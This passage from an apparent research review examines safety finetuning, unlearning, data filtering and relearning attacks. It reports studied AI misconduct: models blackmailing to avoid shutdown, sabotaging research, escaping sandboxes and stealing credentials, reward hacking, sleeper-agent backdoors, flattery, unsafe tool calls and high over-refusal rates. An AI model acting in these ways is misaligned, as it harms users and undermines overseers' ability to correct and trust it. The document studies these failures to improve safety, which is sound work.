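The two largest increases partly reflect errors by the judge. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that models trained on multiple-choice questions had begun to answer everything with a single letter, and that the judge had marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Such a measurement can therefore be very misleading. It made the 4-billion-weight Qwen model appear much safer after mathematics training and much more dangerous after multiple-choice training.

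After mathematics training, the larger Llama model appeared safer than the original on one benchmark's questions but less safe on another's. Two automatic judges also gave different results because one measured harmful content and the other measured compliance, and a model can comply with a request by giving a safe answer.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether a model's answers are coherent before interpreting its safety score. Claims that a model has lost its refusals are more convincing when it can still do other things well. The science scores reported by Guo and colleagues make general damage an unlikely explanation for their main result, and OpenAI's benchmark tests do the same for gpt-oss.

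### A pull back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that refusals are fragile because finetuning uses far less data than pretraining. They call a model's tendency to return to its earlier behaviour "elasticity".

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so a better fit to a dataset means better compression. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as safety finetuning, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring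 stretches further.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during finetuning. They trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if the model had no tendency to return to its pretrained behavior.

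In another experiment, closer to the question of lost refusals, the team trained models on a small amount of unsafe data. Models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety fell faster. The decline then slowed, as expected if the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour. Both the rapid fall and the slowing were more pronounced in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

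*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. It argues that examples with large gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the training answers, are especially likely to trigger the return. Guo and colleagues found comparable damage from examples chosen in different ways, which is hard to reconcile with this claim, although the two papers select examples by different measures.

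Elasticity probably can't explain every loss of refusals. A model that only returned to its pretrained behaviour should comply about as often as a base model. The base models that Nguyen and colleagues tested complied with at most 72% of the StrongREJECT requests. Many of Yong and Bach's reasoning models gave harmful answers more often than that on a version of the same benchmark. The two teams scored answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that later training can also teach a model to comply. Ji and colleagues found evidence that old behaviour returns easily, but they measured only how positive or safe the outputs were, so they didn't test whether dangerous skills return too.

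## Comparison with methods meant to remove knowledge

HH finetuning never rewards a model for forgetting, so the fact that knowledge survives it doesn't show how hard knowledge is to remove. Developers who want a model to lack certain knowledge can try to take it out of the finished model, which is called unlearning, or keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data. If unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, HH finetuning very probably does too.

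### How unlearning works

Researchers first formalised unlearning to handle demands to delete data, for example on privacy grounds. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes two standards. Exact unlearning produces a model statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. This takes far too much computation for a large language model, so researchers settle for approximate unlearning, which allows some difference from the retrained model.

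One common method, gradient difference, uses two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain:

total loss = −(loss on the forget text) + α × (loss on the retain text)

Because of the minus sign, training lowers the total partly by making the model *worse* at predicting the forget text. The second term protects the model's other abilities, and α sets how strongly. If α is too low, the model can lose much of its general ability.

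Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to shift the activations in some layers toward a random direction when it reads text on the unwanted subject, and to keep them unchanged for other text. Later layers then receive noise instead of information about the subject.

Some methods intervene while the model is running instead of changing its weights, for instance by editing its activations or filtering its written reasoning. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods, notes that these runtime methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge in place.

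### Whether unlearning deletes anything

Deeb and Roger ran their relearning test on three methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, and counted only settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

The figure of at least 88% recovery is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the retrained model scores 53%, the ratio is 88%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the retrained model has regained 28 of the original model's 35 points above chance, or 80%, which still means most of the knowledge was left in the weights.

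Newer methods have not settled whether unlearning removes knowledge. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that initially scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting the right things and keeping the rest, tested with questions about invented authors. Its nearest rival, PDU, scored 0.83. Both methods did worse after one pass of training on the forgotten material. Part of that decline is reteaching, since the retraining data contained the answers. But the test was also fairly easy, because models learn about the invented authors in a short extra round of finetuning, and Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust on such facts than on those from pretraining.

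*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for the fragility. A model's activations vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Existing methods mostly change the dominant directions, and further training easily reverses those changes. The paper's method targets the minor directions, and models treated with it regained much less knowledge in tests on biology, cybersecurity and historical dates.

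This is real progress against an attacker, but the knowledge may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger point out that a method can slow relearning just by making the model harder to train.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Data filtering avoids these doubts about hidden knowledge because it removes the material before the model can learn from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless but closely related material as a stand-in for dangerous text.

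Their filter had two stages. A program first searched for terms that a language model had listed from about 24,000 scientific documents. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in without further checks. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove, using 0.83% as much computing as training the model. For their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training text.

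They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall overall.

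For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model after pretraining. Earlier work had found circuit breaking to be the most tamper-resistant method of its kind. Like RMU, it trains the model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well.

The filtered models resisted further training on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the models protected only after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. If those articles had taught the tested biology, the filtered models would have improved too, so evidently they didn't teach it and circuit breaking had only suppressed knowledge the model still had.

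O'Brien and colleagues did not test ordinary refusal training this way, but they report that other researchers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps. If restoring an ability takes 300 steps and teaching it takes 10,000, the ratio is 3%, which is well within the range for suppression. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and amounts of text per step.

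### Facts supplied in the prompt

The researchers also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, but the models with circuit breaking often failed even though the prompt contained the answer.

Filtering therefore removed facts but left the model able to read and use them. A filtered model with a search tool could regain much of what it lacks, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same tool could look up the material directly. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied it with the facts.

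The researchers also had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with false biology and added these to the training text, expecting the false facts to interfere with later learning. This failed, and the filtered models often scored higher on biology questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing. If so, scores on such tests may depend heavily on guessing.

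### Filtering by document and by word

Anthropic's own experiment, published the same month, had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about these subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Filtering caused no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code.

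Two thirds of that small lead remained after filtering, so either the filter missed relevant documents or the model worked out answers from ordinary science. The team did not test how the filtered model would respond to further training. They also found that a classifier's test results can be misleading. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents in a synthetic test made the filter less effective when they added it as a second check on real pretraining text.

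Part of the difficulty is that dangerous and useful sentences appear in the same documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology, the nearest subject, and had no visible effect on more distant ones.

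Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU. At first, RMU made their model much worse at medical text than filtering did, so a test given right after unlearning would have made RMU look like the better way to remove knowledge. But when they trained the models on medical papers, the RMU model improved almost immediately. The model with the strictest token filter needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered model, and this gap grew with model size.

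### Protein models

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published results on models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Developers usually release these models' weights, and the main safeguard is filtering the pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that either included or excluded viral proteins.

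In one test, models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and were scored by how well their predictions correlated with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 between the smallest and largest filtered ones. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. The filter therefore reduced performance mainly on viral proteins, and the reduction was greater in larger models.

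Training on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance, and for the largest model this took less than $80 of computing. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the safeguard "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, if someone already had suitable training text.

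A model trained on filtered data never had the knowledge, so the small amount of training needed to add it shows how quickly a competent model can learn a narrow subject, not that filtering failed. Under the definition used so far, filtering removes an ability completely, but an attacker can still add it with little training. Whether finetuning removed an ability and whether a model is safe to release are therefore separate questions.

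This may take more money and computing in practice. The protein sequences are public, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests together cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous text would be harder to assemble. Larger protein models also needed more computing. On one test, the amount rose by a factor of three to six between 650 million and 3 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, so it is unclear how far that trend continues.

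The study also gives a new example of further training that raises a score when there is no hidden ability to recover. The team trained the filtered model on mutation data for *non-viral* proteins, which the filter had allowed, and this closed 63% of the gap in viral score between it and the original unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a clear gap remained between the two.

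### The methods side by side

| | HH finetuning | Unlearning | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which answers the model tends to give | How easily the model can use chosen knowledge | What the model learns in the first place |
| Cost to general ability | Little in large models, apart from over-refusal | Small at mild settings, severe at strong ones | None measured on distant subjects, sometimes a slight loss on neighbouring ones |
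| Cost of restoring the ability | Usually small | Usually small, though some newer methods raise it | About the same as teaching it, which can still be under $100 of computing |
| Harms covered | Any that judges can recognise in an answer, including insults and bad advice | Knowledge that developers can collect in a forget set | Specialised facts, unless someone supplies them in the prompt |

The last row is an advantage of HH finetuning. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which developers filtered out toxic text and then trained the models to be safe. Some of these models were easier to provoke than models trained on the toxic text. A model can insult someone without any special knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to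 help with anything.

### The case for suppression

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also takes it away from users who need it. Someone designing a vaccine has to know how a pathogen works, and someone fixing a program has to understand how an attacker would break it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) sorts its prompts into three levels of risk. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict the highest level and leave the lowest open to everyone. The middle level covers risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss with a model, which is hard to arrange if the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

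Suppression is also easier to adjust after release. Anthropic, for example, loosened its biology blocks, and in SecureBio's regular tests, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026.

Filtering can also allow for trusted users, though less simply. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive material only when the model is working for a trusted user. The open-book results suggest this would work for facts, but it would probably work less well for skills that take long practice, such as finding flaws in large programs.

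Another argument for suppression is that a model may have to understand harm to refuse it. The experiments with toxic text support this, but the medical ones don't. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with the strictest token filter refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

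The researchers think the token-filtered model learned to recognise unfamiliar material, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic. But filtered models were worse than models that know the subject at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer would have trouble using one to allow questions about neurology while refusing those about infectious disease.

Suppression is easiest to defend when the developer keeps the weights private and can monitor how people use the model. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which led the filtering study, concedes that suppression is plausible, but only in this setting. Suppression still depends on the developer protecting the weights from theft.

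### When the weights are public

Developers can't enforce any of those controls once they release a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can switch off the outside classifiers and retrain the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Suppression then only delays people who don't know how to undo it. If the knowledge has been removed, anyone who wants to restore it at least has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

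Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026, just after releasing the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company wants to find out whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, which it calls an open research question. It sees the most promise in abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and cites the filtering work by O'Brien and Chen and their colleagues as early evidence.

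The company gives two reasons for doubt. A model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed, and dangerous technical knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge. The first doubt grows with every generation of models, and experiments on models with 7 billion weights or fewer can't settle it. The second is probably most serious for cybersecurity. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Much of that ability is presumably ordinary programming skill, which no developer would filter out of a general-purpose model.

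Attackers may also need less expertise than before. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists help with removing safeguards from open biological models as one way language models could increase biosecurity risk. It concludes that data filtering slows or deters misuse of such models but doesn't block it.

Thinking Machines Lab therefore doesn't rely on removal alone. It decided to release Inkling after outside testing and a study of what the model could do with further training, because it judged the model unlikely to add much risk beyond existing open models. For more capable models, it proposes widening access in stages, from monitored use by a few people to general use and perhaps eventually to open weights. At an intermediate stage, customers could finetune a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company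 could watch for misuse and withdraw access. It hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

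## Behaviour in situations the training did not cover

A model that has learned not to insult people may have become more considerate in general, or it may only have learned what to write in conversations like those it was trained on. The difference shows in unfamiliar situations. Bai and colleagues wanted assistants that were helpful, honest and harmless "truly, thoroughly, and fundamentally". They worried that their models were aligned only "on the surface", partly because of their tests of bias.

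Finetuned models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group in a test where they completed sentences such as "The Atheist man was very" and a program scored how positive the results were. The team found it hard to say whether the differences between groups had changed. The scoring was also crude, giving a respectful description of an atheist's scepticism a score close to zero.

Bai and colleagues tested for gender bias with sentences like "The CEO was a". The finetuned models were less than a tenth as likely as the plain ones to continue with a gendered word, which left too few cases to measure. The researchers then reworded the test so that a gendered word would fit naturally. The finetuned models still showed the plain models' biases, and the largest resembled plain models running at a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words. Finetuning had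 changed how the models completed one kind of sentence but left the underlying associations mostly unchanged. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to the method or their particular data.

When a prompt contains faulty code, a helpful programmer would still write correct code, while a text predictor may continue in the same faulty style. In tests with such prompts, HH-finetuned models did no better than the coding models they were finetuned from. The finetuning data contained hardly any code, so the training had not covered this situation.

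### Flattery

Other tendencies spread much more widely, including unwanted ones such as sycophancy, which is telling users what they would like to hear. Perez and colleagues introduced a test in 2022 that counts how often a model agrees with an opinion the user has just expressed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses this test and a stricter one, which counts how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one because the user objected.

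*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports flattery in all five assistants examined, across four kinds of writing task. The researchers then looked for a cause in records of human choices, including the HH data, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Optimising answers for a preference model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

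*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a newer analysis, re-examined the HH data and two other collections, taking into account whether the user's claim was right. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. The data seems to favour flattery in some cases but not others, so it can explain only part of models' tendency to flatter.

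Sycophancy persists in recent models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them on 390 scenarios that invite flattery. Grok 4.6 failed 26.2% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%, with the others in between. In 110 further scenarios, where the user deserved some validation, seven of the eight models withheld it at most 5.5% of the time. An instruction to put accuracy first made seven of the models significantly colder, so such a prompt is a poor substitute for good judgement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) surveyed 102 other models from 17 companies. Every one gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

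These surveys test finished products, so they can't show how much of the flattery HH finetuning added. Testing base models would help, but these models often make up more questions instead of answering, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* had to filter out such replies.

### From conversation to action

HH data consists of conversations, but many assistants now work as agents. They make tool calls, which are commands that a program carries out, for example to send a payment or open a patient's file. A model that has learned to answer harmful requests with "I can't help with that" may not have learned to withhold a harmful tool call.

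In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, with matching versions for plain chat and for a model with tools. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those that requested protected data or left out a required approval. The table covers 384 harmful requests per model.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
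|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Wording may also explain part of the gap between the tool and chat results, since only the tool versions of the requests named particular tools.

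The team found that when tools were available, activations in four of the five models pointed less strongly along the refusal direction described earlier. Restoring this refusal signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call. The weaker signal therefore only partly explains the unsafe calls.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the wording identical and changed only whether the model had tools. Their simulated bank limited transfers to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rule. With tools, it broke the rule or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, it declined to move $2,000 without tools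 but made two transfers of $1,000 with them. The contrast was less clear for Mistral 7B, which also gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of its text answers. Both models are old, and some of the failures may reflect muddled reasoning about the rule more than willingness to break it.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models from early 2026 with requests for forbidden data or actions in six regulated fields. Most of the requests used known tricks for getting past refusals. All six models sometimes made a forbidden tool call and still refused in their final message. Even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of the trials with those instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet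 4.5's. A model that opens a file, sees what it contains and then declines to go on would also count, so some of these cases are less alarming than they sound.

Caution can also carry over too strongly to new situations. In *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and Huang, 2026), GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. Its caution carried over to agent work, but it had trouble judging which actions were permitted.

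In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour or had failed to cover it. The Anthropic researchers now think the gap in coverage was mostly responsible, because nearly all of the HH training for Claude 4 consisted of chat without tools.

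In one experiment, researchers took harmlessness exercises from ordinary chat, added descriptions of tools the model never needed, and made the accompanying instructions more varied, but left the users' requests unchanged. Models trained partly on the altered exercises improved faster on the agent tests, although nothing in the exercises resembled the blackmail in those tests.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar split in November 2025, in a study of reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating at the task. They gave a model knowledge of such cheats, then trained it in environments where cheating worked. At about the time it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. Chat-based safety training then made it behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave in agent tasks.

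### Narrow training with broad effects

The spread from cheating to sabotage resembles emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way changes its behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by finetuning GPT-4o on insecure answers to 6,000 coding requests. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained to give wrong advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

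Earlier safety training limited misalignment only in some cases. A helpful-only GPT-4o trained to imitate bad answers became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. But when OpenAI's o3-mini was trained with reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers.

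To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. They had built the autoencoder from text used in pretraining, so the model probably had some representation of this persona before anyone trained it on bad advice.

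The change was also easy to undo, since 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code. Training can therefore change a model's general conduct greatly without making the change last, and this may also be true of training for good conduct.

The effect also varies across prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the model's activations before finetuning. In all twelve settings tested, the finetuned model showed less misalignment on prompts further from the training data. A model can therefore behave badly on prompts well outside its training data and still behave normally on more distant ones.

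### Training on traits and reasons

If bad conduct can spread from one subject to others, good conduct may too. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tried to make models harmless using training data that didn't mention any harm. The data consisted of 66 statements taken from personality questionnaires or modelled on them. The model learned to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which expressed traits such as malice. During training, an algorithm searched for small changes to the model's activations that would make it answer out of character, and the model learned to give the right answer despite them.

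On six collections of harmful requests, a Llama 3 model's average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. In most of the tests, reversing the traits made the model easier to attack than before, so the content of the statements mattered. A Llama 2 model improved much less. Under one type of attack, its failure rate fell only from 40% to 34%.

Both models had already been through safety training, so the statements may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse rather than created a new one. The over-refusal results also suggest this, since the method's models refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, though they handled plainly harmless requests well.

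OpenAI ran a larger experiment with reinforcement learning, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. A language model turned these into realistic conversations in 12 fields, each with its own marking criteria. The conversations made up 5% of the training data for one model, while a comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training.

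The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, by an average of 9.1 percentage points over the whole set. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. In a stricter version of the experiment, where all the added conversations were about health, the trained model still beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that could only be completed by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1, though it still cheated often.

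The most informative result for HH finetuning comes from a control that used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. None of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas trait training had improved seven of them. The reward had to favour good conduct itself, because reading about difficult situations and learning to be useful in them were not enough. The control doesn't test the harmlessness half of HH finetuning, but it casts doubt on whether the helpfulness half improves a model's character much.

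Some of the gain came from refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the test prompts, while the comparison model refused 13.2%, and its refusal rate in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers kept only the prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did at least as well on all four tests of science, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

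The improvement persisted under some pressure. An instruction to play a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Further training on bad medical advice also did less damage to the trait-trained model's behaviour on other subjects. But the comparison model in that test had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the trait training may not explain the difference.

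Kutasov and colleagues compared showing a model the right action with giving it the reasons. In scenarios that offered the chance, Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime 22% of the time on average. They then trained the model on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which an assistant did the right thing, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the values at stake, the rate fell to about 3%.

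A much less similar dataset worked even better for its size. In it, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, with no tools and no temptation for the assistant itself. Three million tokens of this data brought the rate to about 1%, while the near-copies took 85 million tokens to do the same. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's constitution, the rate was 19%.

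Researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. In one series of experiments, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was aimed at blackmail. The benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. These results are hard to explain if finetuning can teach only fixed responses to familiar requests, but they depend on much richer material than the bare choices between responses in the original HH data.

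### Harms that nobody thought to include

Even this richer training relies on examples that somebody chose or wrote, and a reward can discourage only conduct that appears during training. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, demonstrates this with an extreme case. The researchers planted a harmful behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and HH-style safety training left it in place. If the trigger never occurs during safety training, the model never shows the behaviour there and receives full reward without changing.

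A similar gap can arise without anyone creating it on purpose. Kutasov and colleagues write that they "obviously can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario". They suspect that when safety training gives too little guidance, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour seems to have been tied partly to the Claude character it was trained to play.

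The preference model can fail in the same situations as the assistant. When the team used its scores to select good examples for the blackmail scenarios, the training worked even less well than when they simply selected examples in which the assistant didn't misbehave. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good conduct in this setting. Adding unfamiliar situations to the training prompts is therefore not enough if the preference model hasn't learned to evaluate answers to them.

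New gaps in training keep appearing as developers give models new kinds of work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for it, including a faulty hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. These tests should help with the next such exercise, but developers had to learn of the problem before they could test for it.

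### When tests stop being informative

Training a model on scenarios close to a test it failed can stop the test from detecting the failure without removing the failure elsewhere. Training on near-copies of the blackmail test lowered Claude's score on that test but did not reduce misconduct on a separate automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never trained on near-copies of the test.

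Tests can also miss misconduct that depends on an incentive. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, or when no misconduct would raise its score. The researchers say that ordinary alignment tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

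*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a blog post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often behave worse in practice than one would expect from their system cards. This is one user's impression, but long, hard-to-check work gives a model more room to cut corners than most tests do.

A model that can tell a test from real use, as OpenAI's newest models seem increasingly able to do, might behave well only in the test. Jagadeesh and colleagues considered whether this could explain their results. Sixteen of their 53 tests used data from real ChatGPT traffic or other production use, which a model is less likely to recognise as a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these 16, so its improvement was not confined to artificial prompts.

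However, the average gain on those 16 tests was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The difference may come from the subjects tested or from how much room there was to improve, but it would also appear if the model behaved somewhat better when it recognised a test. Real traffic can't show whether this happens with the most serious kinds of misconduct, because ordinary users hardly ever put a model in a position to commit them.
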